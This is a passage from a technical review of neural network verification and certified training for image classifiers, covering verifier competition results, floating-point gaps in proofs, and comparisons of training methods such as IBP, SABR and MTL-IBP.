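| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
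| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | robustness to changes in one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | about 70,000 | robustness, ε = 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The ACAS Xu results show how much verification has improved. These queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three verifiers now solve all 186 within 116 seconds per query.

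The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN finished every VGG-16 query and left more than a third of the transformer queries undecided. Two things matter more: how many units a perturbation can switch on or off, and how closely straight lines can approximate the network's operations. Transformers are difficult because they multiply activations together and use softmax, which straight lines approximate less closely.

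The percentages also depend on how each benchmark's organisers chose the queries. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out images for which plain CROWN bounds already give a proof, so α,β-CROWN would do better on a random sample. The transformer set also leaves out images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 remaining queries, but this set can't show whether those proofs are right, because a program that always answered "proved" would probably get nearly the same result.

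Verifiers make mistakes. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. On the main benchmarks, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one, on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding. The runner-up, vibecheck, gave none. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

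### What a proof leaves out

A robustness proof covers one perturbation set around one input. If a verifier proves robustness for 60% of the test images, a similar share of new images from the same source is probably robust, but this is a statistical estimate. A proof for ε = 2/255 also does not cover ε = 3/255, or a rotation that moves the image outside the set. The car's specification can cover every sensor reading in a range, not just those near one input, because the engineers could describe that range without using examples.

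The arithmetic is a less obvious gap. Most proofs are about a network that computes with real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to break proofs by MIPVerify, a complete verifier. For each of 64 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they did the following:

1. Darken the image until the verifier only just calls it robust.
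2. Use the verifier to find the point in the perturbation set where the true class has almost its smallest lead.
3. Make random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels until rounding errors tip the prediction into another class.

Tests with five ways of computing the network's convolutions found adversarial examples in 82 of 320 cases. The fastest and least precise method accounted for 32 of the 82.

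Jia and Rinard chose images on which the network was barely robust, so their success rate doesn't apply to ordinary test images. CROWN, whose looser bounds leave some room for error, couldn't prove robustness for any of the darkened MNIST images, although it had done so for 29 of the 32 originals. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger ε guarantees nothing unless the verifier also bounds the rounding errors.

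An attacker who can design the network can do far more damage. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. Szász and colleagues used a unit that computes this sum to switch on a hidden behaviour. Their MNIST network had an accuracy of 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. In other versions, the behaviour depended on the order in which the computer added the numbers. Every verifier they tested missed at least two of the hidden behaviours. A proof can cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations, but that order can change from run to run on a graphics processor.

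### Comparing two runs of a network

To check standard robustness around a test image x, the verifier can compute f(x) once and treat it as a constant, so only x′ varies. A stronger requirement is that any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in a region, give outputs within δ. Both inputs now vary, so the query needs two copies of the network. This doubles the number of inputs and ReLUs and squares the number of possible combinations of ReLU states.

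The bounds also get looser. Take f(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) again, with x and x′ between −1 and 1 and at most 0.1 apart. The slope of f is never more than 1, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1. Interval bounds place each output between −0.5 and 2.5, so they allow a difference of up to 3. Even the exact range of f, from 0.5 to 1.5, allows a difference of up to 1, because it doesn't depend on how close the two inputs are. Linear bounds can take that distance into account, but the best bound they give on the difference here is 0.55.

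Such properties were also awkward to specify, because until 2026 the competition's standard format could not express a query about several runs of one network. Engineers had to build the comparison into the network itself. The new version of the format allows these queries. One new benchmark uses it to test whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output always moves in the expected direction when an input rises. α,β-CROWN refuted all 50 of these queries, each of which took only one pair of inputs that violated the property. It also proved all 194 queries about networks used in databases and video streaming, including some that require monotonicity.

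## How much attack-tested robustness can be proved

Suppose that 90 of 100 test images survive an attack and a verifier proves the property for 30 of them. Each of the other 60 surviving images could be robust but take too long to verify, or could have a violation that the attack missed. A stronger attack in both training and testing would help with missed violations, and a better verifier or a network that is easier to verify would help with slow proofs.

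The verifier's other answers help to tell the two apart. Let S be the share of images that survive the attack, and let P, R and U be the shares that the verifier proves, refutes and leaves undecided. Every proved image survives every attack, so

S = P + refuted survivors + undecided survivors

A refuted survivor is an image on which the attack missed a violation that the verifier found. The attack may have broken some of the undecided images, so the last term is at most U. Hence

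S − P − U ≤ refuted survivors ≤ S − P

If the verifier in the example refutes robustness on 50 images and leaves 20 undecided, the attack missed a violation on at least 40 of the 90 images that survived it. If the verifier refutes robustness on only 10 and leaves 60 undecided, the attack may not have missed any violations.

For this calculation, all the figures must be measured on the same network and images, at the same radius. Many papers report only S and P, and some measure them on different networks.

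### Augmentation, adversarial training and DL2 side by side

Casadio and colleagues compared all three families of training methods on Fashion-MNIST and on a ten-class, greyscale version of the GTSRB traffic signs. Their networks had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. For augmentation, they added two altered copies of each training image, made either with uniform random noise or with FGSM. For adversarial training, they used PGD. They also trained with DL2 on three properties: standard robustness with δ = 10, Lipschitz robustness with L = 10, and strong classification robustness with a threshold of 0.52. The training radius was 0.1 throughout. The table shows clean accuracy in percent.

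| Training | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| Augmentation, random noise | 88.6 | 92.8 |
| Augmentation, FGSM | 88.8 | 94.5 |
| Adversarial | 85.1 | 83.5 |
| DL2, standard robustness | 88.2 | 93.3 |
| DL2, strong classification robustness | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| DL2, Lipschitz robustness | 86.6 | 93.1 |

Adversarial training lost the most clean accuracy, almost nine points on the traffic signs. The comparison is not quite even, because adversarial training replaces the loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones, while the DL2 networks kept the full clean loss and added the constraint loss with a weight of only 0.2.

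Adversarial training gave the best protection against attacks on standard and strong classification robustness, closely followed by DL2 with the Lipschitz constraint. Both kinds of augmentation left the networks less robust than ordinary training did. Casadio and colleagues suspected that the networks were too small to benefit from the extra images, so they repeated the test with an 18-layer convolutional network. Augmentation did improve on ordinary training there, so the harm seems specific to small networks, but augmentation still protected less well than every other method.

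Training with DL2 on either of the other two constraints protected networks against fewer kinds of attack. Networks trained for strong classification robustness gained nothing against attacks on standard robustness, and the reverse was also broadly true. Attacks on the Lipschitz condition were the hardest to resist, and only the Fashion-MNIST network trained on that condition showed any resistance to them.

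#### What Marabou proved

For verification, Casadio and colleagues trained smaller versions of four of these networks, with 30 hidden units instead of 100, and ran Marabou on 200 test images from each dataset. The table shows the percentage of images for which Marabou proved each property.

| Images and property | Ordinary | DL2, strong classification | DL2, standard | DL2, Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
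| Fashion-MNIST, classification robustness | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard robustness | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Traffic signs, classification robustness | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Traffic signs, standard robustness | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |

Lipschitz training clearly helped most, but the 100% is for standard robustness with δ = 10, a loose condition that guarantees the label only if the true class leads by more than 20. The Lipschitz condition used in training is at least ten times as strict, so a network could violate it by a wide margin and still satisfy standard robustness. For classification robustness, which does guarantee the label, the proved share was 34% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.5% on the traffic signs.

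Marabou did not prove the Lipschitz condition itself for any image on any network. Casadio and colleagues say the property is very hard to satisfy and also beyond what current verifiers can handle. Their table reports only the share of images for which it was proved, so either problem could explain the 0%.

Some of the smaller differences mean very little. The rise from 1.5% to 2.0% is only one more proof on 200 images, four instead of three, but Casadio and colleagues take it as confirmation that training on a stronger property improves a weaker one. The 65.8% figure is odd, because each of 200 images should count for half a percentage point. It would fit 131 proofs out of 199 images, so the percentage may leave out an image that Marabou did not finish.

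The study by Casadio and colleagues can't show how much of the robustness measured by attacks was real. They attacked networks with 100 hidden units but verified networks with 30, and they did not separate images where robustness was disproved from images where the verifier reached no answer. They also never verified the networks trained with data augmentation or adversarial training, so their ranking of the three families of training methods is based only on attacks.

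### A perfect attack score

The 2024 comparison of differentiable logics has the figures that Casadio and colleagues left out. Flinkow and colleagues trained tiny convolutional networks on MNIST so that the logit of the true class stays at or above 3 everywhere within ε = 0.4. (They thought they couldn't verify standard robustness because it involves two runs of the network, although Casadio and colleagues had already done so with Marabou by comparing against a fixed output.)

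Constraint security was 100% with both DL2 and the fuzzy comparison, so all 500 images in the verification test count as survivors and the division is exact. Marabou's time limit was 30 seconds per image. The table gives the number of images at each radius.

| Training | Radius | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.1 | 495 | 1 | 4 |
| DL2 | 0.2 | 384 | 29 | 87 |
| DL2 | 0.3 | 183 | 148 | 169 |
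| DL2 | 0.4 | 73 | 283 | 144 |
| Fuzzy | 0.1 | 498 | 1 | 1 |
| Fuzzy | 0.2 | 368 | 29 | 103 |
| Fuzzy | 0.3 | 157 | 144 | 199 |
| Fuzzy | 0.4 | 27 | 266 | 207 |

At the training radius, the score under attack was perfect, but the attack had missed a violation on 57% of the images with DL2 and 53% with fuzzy logic. The verifier could confirm only 14.6% and 5.4% of the images, respectively.

Flinkow and colleagues report higher percentages, 20.5% and 9.2%, because they divide by the number of images that Marabou finished. For DL2 that is 73 out of 356, which excludes the 144 timeouts. These percentages are fair estimates only if the unfinished images would give similar results to the finished ones, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

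The timeouts also make it unclear which of the two logics produces more robust networks. At ε = 0.4, the verifier proved robustness for far more images with DL2 than with fuzzy logic. But the true share of robust images lies between 14.6% and 43.4% for DL2 and between 5.4% and 46.8% for fuzzy logic, so a faster verifier could reverse the order.

The network with ordinary training had the most misleading score. Its constraint security at ε = 0.4 was 79.7%, yet Marabou refuted the constraint for all 500 images. Flinkow and colleagues say the score is high because a network can satisfy the constraint by giving every class a high logit. That may explain why most points in the perturbation set satisfy the constraint, but not why the attack failed to find the points that violate it.

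A flat loss is a more likely reason, since both logics give PGD a zero gradient wherever the logit is at or above 3. Flinkow and colleagues do name a poorly configured attack as one cause of the gap between security and proof. They used Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, but changing the step size doesn't help when the gradient is zero.

### Fuzzy logics, DL2 and QLL on the same task

The condition in the 2024 experiment constrains one logit and doesn't guarantee that the predicted label stays the same. In their 2026 work on QLL, Flinkow and colleagues also trained networks for classification robustness, on MNIST at ε = 0.2. They attacked each network twice, once with the loss from the logic used to train it and once with the QLL loss, then ran Marabou with a 30-second limit on a random subset of the test images. They don't state the subset's size, but the printed averages are consistent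 with 100 images. The table gives averages over several runs, in percent.

| Training | Survive own attack | Survive QLL attack | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 63.2 | 26.4 |
| Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Product | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
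| Yager | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| STL (ν = 5) | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL (p = 5) | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |

For the fuzzy logics, essentially the whole gap between attack-tested and proved robustness comes from violations that the attack missed. Networks trained with these logics scored 92–95% under their own attacks, but Marabou refuted robustness on at least 99.5% of the images. PGD with the QLL loss also found violations on almost all of the images, so a verifier wasn't needed to discover this.

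For DL2, 70.4% of the images survived its own attack, but Marabou proved robust or left undecided only 36.8%, so the attack missed violations for at least 33.6% of the images. Only 23.1% survived the QLL attack, which is below 36.8%, so the QLL attack may not have missed any.

For the QLL networks, the share of images that withstood the PGD attack is about 22 points higher than the share proved robust, and undecided images could account for the whole gap. PGD broke 32.2% of the images, while Marabou refuted robustness for only 24.0%. Some of the images that Marabou left undecided probably have violations that PGD had already found, although the two percentages come from different samples. Running PGD first and passing only the unbroken images to Marabou would have settled those cases with little compute.

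The results vary widely between runs. For QLL, the standard deviation is 23 points for the proved share and 29 for the undecided share, so a single training run could end far from the 46% average. The results are steadier at half the radius, where Marabou proved 88.2% of the images for QLL, 38.6% for DL2 and still none for the fuzzy logics.

#### When slow proofs explain the whole gap

For strong classification robustness at ε = 0.1, neither attack succeeded on any image with the STL and QLL networks. Marabou proved the property for 93.4% of the images and timed out on the other 6.6%. At ε = 0.05, it proved the property for every image. The DL2 networks also scored 100% under their own attack, but Marabou refuted the property for 46.6% of their images and proved it for only 24.2%.

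STL and QLL have identical results here because they give this formula the same loss. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's introduction that QLL networks are verified at substantially higher rates than any competitor on every constraint tested.

#### The QLL attack also misses violations

On the dice photographs, even the stronger attack missed many violations. After QLL training, 49.7% of the images survived the QLL attack, but Marabou proved the property for only 14.7%, refuted it for 79.4% and left 5.9% undecided. The property therefore held for at most 20.6% of the images, so the attack missed a violation on at least 29%.

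That assumes the attack and the verifier searched the same perturbation set, as the paper's definitions imply. The test set has only 68 images, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance.

#### Two figures for the same constraint

For Fashion-MNIST, Flinkow and colleagues used a rule that the true class of a clothing image must score at least as high as every footwear class, and the true class of a footwear image at least as high as every clothing class. After QLL training, the rule was proved for 97.4% of the test images according to the paper's introduction, but 87.2% according to its main table.

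Both figures are correct but describe different networks. The main table uses the hardness p = 5, while the full results in the appendix show that 97.4% is the result for p = 1. The introduction also quotes STL's best result, 28.4%, instead of the 25.8% in the main table. Choosing the settings after seeing the proof results makes 97.4% and 28.4% slightly optimistic, but the difference between them is too large for this to matter.

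The rule places no condition on pictures of trousers and bags, which belong to neither group, so the verifier can prove it for them automatically. These pictures make up about a fifth of Fashion-MNIST. With ordinary training, Marabou proved the rule for 19.0% of the sampled images in every run, as one would expect if trousers and bags made up 19% of the sample and it proved nothing else.

If so, a fairer score leaves those images out. Excluding them widens QLL's lead on this rule, because QLL drops only from 97.4% to 96.8%, while DL2 falls from 31.0% to 14.8%, the best STL setting from 28.4% to 11.6%, and ordinary training from 19.0% to zero.

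### Adversarially trained networks as test cases for verifiers

The experiments so far varied the network and kept the verifier fixed. Several groups that develop verifiers have instead tested new methods on the same adversarially trained networks for years, and their results show how much robustness earlier verifiers had failed to prove.

In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used 200 test images for each network, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They skipped images that the network misclassified either without an attack or under a 200-step PGD attack, so the accuracy under attack is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove. The table compares this limit with the percentage of images certified by plain CROWN bounds, by β-CROWN with branch and bound, and by a later method, BICCOS.

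| Network | Survive PGD | CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 76.5 | 1.0 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 50.0 | 35.5 | 44.0 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 65.0 | 21.5 | 46.5 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 63.5 | 43.5 | 54.0 | 62.0 |

The networks are the same in every column, so each increase represents robustness they already had. On the MNIST network, CROWN proved two images out of 200 and BICCOS proved 151. Of the 75.5 points that separated CROWN from the attack, at least 74.5 were due to loose bounds. From the CROWN result alone, someone might have wrongly concluded that adversarial training gave this network almost no real robustness.

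More computing time doesn't help if the method is unsuitable. On the MNIST network, a verifier based on semidefinite programming, a more computationally intensive way to bound the network's outputs, took over 20 hours per image and proved robustness for 43.4% of images. β-CROWN took 21 seconds per image on average and proved it for 70.5%.

CNN-B-Adv is the least settled case. On this network, 21 of the 200 images (10.5%) withstood the attack, but BICCOS didn't prove them robust. The published figures don't distinguish images that BICCOS found to be vulnerable from those on which it timed out, so any number of the 21 could be vulnerable.

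#### Reusing finished parts of the search

BICCOS gets its extra proofs by reusing work that branch and bound normally throws away. Suppose the verifier proves the property for the part of the problem in which units 1 and 3 are both off. No counterexample can exist there, so the rest of the search may assume that at least one of the two is on. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, write this as

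z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

where z is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. The bounding method lets z take values in between, and the inequality, called a cut, rules out some of those values. This can tighten the bounds even in parts of the search that have not yet split on either unit.

The method then tries to shorten each cut. If the proof still works without the assumption about unit 1, the cut needs to include only unit 3. Shorter cuts exclude much more, since a cut involving two units rules out a quarter of the combinations of their states, while one involving ten units rules out one in 1,024.

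*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), a newer addition to the same verifier, shrinks the set of inputs instead. It uses the linear condition that each split places on the input. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1, and a split requires x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≤ 0. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0, and x₂ can also be at most 0, by the same reasoning. The box of possible inputs shrinks to a quarter of its area, so the verifier can tighten its bounds on every unit in the network. For one network with three hidden layers, tightening them this way took 0.3 seconds per part of the search, compared with 10 seconds to recalculate all the bounds.

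Clipping cut the number of parts by up to 96% on some benchmarks, but it had a much smaller effect on certified accuracy. On CNN-B-Adv, it raised certified accuracy from 51.0% with BICCOS alone to 51.5%, a difference of one image. The 51.0% is lower than the 54.5% in the BICCOS paper, so differences in the test set-up apparently matter more here than clipping does.

All the CIFAR-10 results in this group use a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the 8/255 used in the usual robustness rankings. They support the view that adversarial training produces substantial provable robustness in small networks at small radii, but they don't show how much of a 70% AutoAttack score at 8/255 a verifier could confirm.

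### Which violations does PGD miss?

Exact verification can determine whether the remaining images in such a gap are robust or have violations that the attack missed. On the small MNIST network that Wong, Rice and Kolter checked exactly, PGD missed violations on about one image in a hundred, far fewer than in the experiments with differentiable logics. Cross-entropy has no flat region where the prediction is correct, which probably explains much of the difference.

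PGD is most likely to miss a violation that lies close to the edge of the perturbation set. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared PGD's results with the exact size of the smallest change that alters a network's prediction. PGD almost always succeeded when that change was much smaller than ε. As the change approached ε, the success rate fell sharply on every network tested.

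The linear score with 784 weights shows why few allowed perturbations produce such violations. For an image with a margin of 0.2, moving every pixel in the right direction by about a quarter of the allowed distance is enough to erase the margin. If the margin is 0.78, just under the largest possible drop of 0.784, the pixels must move in the right direction by an average of 99.5% of the allowed distance, which puts the image near one corner of the allowed region. PGD would still find this corner for a linear score, because the gradient is constant. In a deep network the gradient changes as the pixels move, and the search can easily end up in a different corner.

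This is a particular problem for adversarial training. Training against PGD pushes the nearest violations farther from the input, and some may stop just inside ε, where PGD is weakest. *Evaluating Robustness* points out that someone could deliberately train a network this way to look robust under PGD while remaining vulnerable at the same radius.

Other attacks have found some of these violations. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) used sound bounds, like those in a verifier, to choose promising regions for a gradient attack. On three adversarially trained MNIST networks, this attack broke an average of 47% more images than PGD (for example, about 15% of images if PGD had broken 10%). The result counts against the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that no attack using gradients does much better than PGD, although this attack also uses the bounds.

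*Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) reports a similar weakness. Adversarial training lowered PGD's success rate on MNIST from 96.8% to 4.9%, but an attack that also accounts for which ReLUs are on or off did significantly better than PGD on the adversarially trained networks. If such a network has 95% accuracy under PGD, that figure is therefore best read as an upper bound on its robust accuracy, even when PGD has run until it stops improving.

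### Training for ReLU stability

Better attacks reduce the number of missed violations. The number of undecided images can be reduced by using a better verifier or by training the network to have fewer unstable ReLUs. A ReLU is stable on a perturbation set if it is on for every input in the set or off for every input. Verifiers need to split only on unstable ReLUs. In the worst case, 50 unstable ReLUs give about 10¹⁵ combinations of states to consider, while 20 give about a million.

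Ordinary adversarial training has no reason to keep units stable. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues therefore added a penalty to it. During training they compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the input of every ReLU, and add

−tanh(1 + l · u)

for each unit to the loss. If l and u have opposite signs, the unit may be unstable, and l · u is negative. For l = −1 and u = 2 the penalty is +0.76. If training moves both limits above zero, say to 0.1 and 2.6, it falls to −0.85. Moving both below zero works equally well, so the penalty doesn't favour switching units on or off.

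They combined this with methods that set many weights to zero, which tightens the limits and shrinks the verification problem. The sparser weights alone made some previously infeasible problems manageable, and the stability penalty sped up verification by a further 4 to 13 times.

If every unit is stable on a perturbation set, the network is linear there, but it can still be as fragile as the 784-weight score. The penalty turns undecided images into decided ones, and the adversarial part of the training still has to ensure that most of them are proved robust. The penalty also leaves the network less freedom to fit the data, because the network must be linear around every training image.

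## Certified training: minimising a proven bound

The stability penalty makes a network easier to verify once training is over. Certified training goes further and puts sound bounds, of the kind a verifier uses, into the training loss itself. For any network and image,

loss at the attacked point ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from sound bounds

Certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss at the attacked point. A bound below log 2 proves that the network classifies the image correctly under every perturbation in the set. But the bound can be far above the true worst-case loss, and training then gives up accuracy to remove errors that no perturbation in the set can cause.

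### Interval bounds as a training loss

Most certified training uses interval bound propagation (IBP), the cheapest kind of sound bound. The method dates from 2018. For every unit in the network, the program keeps a centre μ and a radius r, so the unit's value lies between μ − r and μ + r. For each training image it does the following:

1. Start with the pixel values as the centres and ε as every radius.
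2. At a linear layer with weights W and constants b, replace μ with Wμ + b and r with |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. At a ReLU, apply the function to both ends of each interval, then work out the new centre and radius.
4. At the last layer, compute a lower limit mᵢ on the true class's lead over each other class i.
5. Compute the cross-entropy as if these limits were the actual leads, which gives log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ)).

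Gradient descent can lower this number like any other loss. If the loss is below log 2, the sum is below 1, so every mᵢ is positive and robustness is proven for that image.

Take an input (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1 and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The true class has the logit h₁ and the only other class has 2h₂. Before the ReLU, the first unit has centre 0.5 and radius 0.3, and the second has centre 0 and radius 0.2. After it, h₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. The lead, h₁ − 2h₂, is therefore at least

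0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.2

and the bound loss is log(1 + e^0.2) = 0.798. That is above log 2 ≈ 0.693, so there is no proof. Yet the network is robust here. Its smallest lead is 0.2, for example at (0.4, 0.6), and its worst-case loss is 0.598. The interval calculation combined the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which occur at different inputs.

Training on the bound can close this gap by changing the network. The gradient lowers the constant in h₂, and once the constant reaches −1.2, the unit is off everywhere in the perturbation set. The lead is then just h₁, and the bound of 0.2 is exact. Adversarial training wouldn't necessarily make this change, because h₂ is already zero at (0.4, 0.6). The change also removes a unit that the network might have used. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports that certified networks have sparser activations, meaning more of their units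 are off.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) say in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that IBP training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, which is less than adversarial training takes with even two attack steps.

### Why ε has to grow slowly

Starting with the full ε usually fails, because the intervals in an untrained network are very wide. Suppose each unit has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 and random signs. Ordinary signals partly cancel, so they stay roughly the same size from layer to layer (√100 × 0.1 = 1). Interval radii never cancel, so each layer multiplies them by 100 × 0.1 = 10. A ReLU halves an interval centred on zero, which reduces the factor to about 5 per layer. Six such layers turn a radius of 2/255 into more than 100. The loss is then also around 100, and the easiest way to lower it is to shrink the weights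 until the network gives the same output for every image.

The usual remedy is a schedule, which Kaulen and colleagues describe in their 2026 comparison of methods. The network first trains on clean images alone. Then ε rises from zero to its final value during a ramp-up phase, exponentially for the first quarter and linearly after that. The original version also shifted gradually from the clean loss to the bound loss:

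κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (bound loss)

with κ falling from 1 to 0. Early IBP training needed hundreds of passes through the data for the ramp-up. In 2021 Shi and colleagues shortened this with smaller starting weights, batch normalisation and a penalty on exploding intervals. A typical CIFAR-10 run at 2/255 now has 160 passes, of which 80 are ramp-up.

### The paradox of loose bounds

Networks trained on linear bounds tend to do worse than those trained on interval bounds, even though linear bounds are usually much tighter. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work.

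Jovanović and colleagues argued in 2022 that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise, because it can jump when the weights change slightly and depends on them in a more complicated way. A single ReLU can show such a jump. Suppose its input z lies between −1 and u. A linear method bounds ReLU(z) from below with a line αz, and a common rule picks the slope that leaves the least area between the upper and lower lines. This gives α = 0 when u is just under 1 and α = 1 when u is just over 1, so the lower limit on ReLU(z) drops from 0 to −1 although the input range has barely changed. Interval bounds keep the limit at 0 throughout. Choosing the best slope for every unit would remove this jump, but would require solving another optimisation problem in each training step.

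Mao and colleagues argued in 2024 that IBP training changes the network so that its interval bounds become tighter. Consider two layers without ReLUs, where the first computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second adds them. If each input can move by ε, the result, 2x₁, can move by 2ε. Interval arithmetic gives 4ε because it adds the radii even though x₂ cancels. Its bounds are exact only when no such cancellation happens between layers, so training on them favours weights that avoid it. Mao and colleagues found that IBP-trained networks do have tighter interval bounds in this sense than networks trained by other methods.

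That leaves the network with fewer ways to fit the data. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the IBP network in *CTBENCH* classified 67.5% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 56.0%. An adversarially trained network of the same basic design classifies about 88% of clean images correctly.

CROWN-IBP (2020) is a compromise that uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. It can also shift from linear to interval bounds during the ramp-up. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the right amount of shifting depends on the radius. It worked best to keep most of the linear bounds at 2/255 and to drop nearly all of them at 8/255.

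### Mixing the attack with the bound

The more recent methods combine an attack with interval bounds. MTL-IBP does this in the most direct way, with the loss

α · (bound loss) + (1 − α) · (attack loss)

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives IBP training. In the example above, the attack loss is 0.598 and the bound loss is 0.798, so α = 0.5 gives 0.698. A related method, CC-IBP, mixes the leads before computing the loss. In the same example, the leads of 0.2 and −0.2 average to 0, which gives a loss of 0.693.

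SABR applies interval arithmetic to a smaller box around an attacked point. Suppose a pixel is originally 0.40, ε is 0.1 and the small box has radius 0.01. If the attack moves the pixel to 0.50, SABR moves the centre back to 0.49 so that the box stays inside the perturbation set, and computes bounds for values from 0.48 to 0.50. A box of zero size again gives adversarial training, and a full-size box gives IBP.

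Between the two ends, neither loss is a sound bound on the worst case, so a low training loss does not prove robustness and the guarantee has to come from a verifier afterwards. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network with SABR's published settings at 2/255, plain CROWN bounds proved robustness for 46.3% of the test images. The original SABR paper reported 62.8%, using a verifier with branch and bound. For IBP the corresponding figures are 53.2% and 52.9%, so there the simple bounds already prove robustness for almost all the images that can be verified.

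The best mixtures at the smaller radius are close to adversarial training. In the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues list for 2/255, α is 0.001 or 0.002, and SABR's boxes have 1–3% of the full radius. At 8/255, α is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the boxes have 30–50% of the radius. Even a weight of 0.002 can matter, because interval bounds on a network that isn't trained for them can be very large. A bound loss of 100 would add 0.2 to the total loss.

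Melis and colleagues varied the weight α in a loss similar to that of MTL-IBP, using TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network made fewer mistakes, but then fell steeply as the networks became too hard to verify.

### Comparing methods fairly

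Each new method beat the previous ones in its own paper, but the papers often used different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. *CTBENCH* implemented the methods in one library and tuned them all. Almost every method did better than its original paper had reported, and the newer methods' lead over the older ones shrank considerably.

That benchmark still compared one network per method, which can mislead because a method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy when its settings change. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which no other network found is better on both measures. For each method and radius, they ran an automatic search three times, training 100 networks each time, then ran α,β-CROWN on the best ones with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All the networks use CNN7, a standard seven-layer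 convolutional design. The table shows three points from each CIFAR-10 front, as clean accuracy / certified accuracy in percent.

| Radius and method | Highest clean | Middle | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, IBP | 75.3 / 54.3 | 71.4 / 55.5 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 79.5 / 54.1 | 77.7 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| 2/255, SABR | 83.1 / 60.0 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 81.5 / 62.8 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 79.1 / 64.6 |
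| 8/255, IBP | 62.2 / 28.3 | 56.9 / 32.8 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| 8/255, CROWN-IBP | 61.4 / 28.7 | 55.1 / 33.8 | 49.7 / 34.8 |
| 8/255, SABR | 59.1 / 28.7 | 58.1 / 31.6 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | 58.8 / 32.6 | 55.0 / 34.7 | 51.9 / 35.7 |

Adding an attack to certified training clearly helps at 2/255. SABR and MTL-IBP have certified accuracies more than 8 points above the best IBP network and are far more accurate on clean images. SABR's middle network loses 0.4 points of certified accuracy but gains 2 points of clean accuracy, so a single result is a poor summary of the method.

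At 8/255, the four methods' best certified accuracies are within one percentage point of each other. IBP has the highest clean accuracy in the table, and every method contributes networks to the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled. Their results on MNIST at ε = 0.3 look similar, with all four methods at roughly 93–94% certified accuracy.

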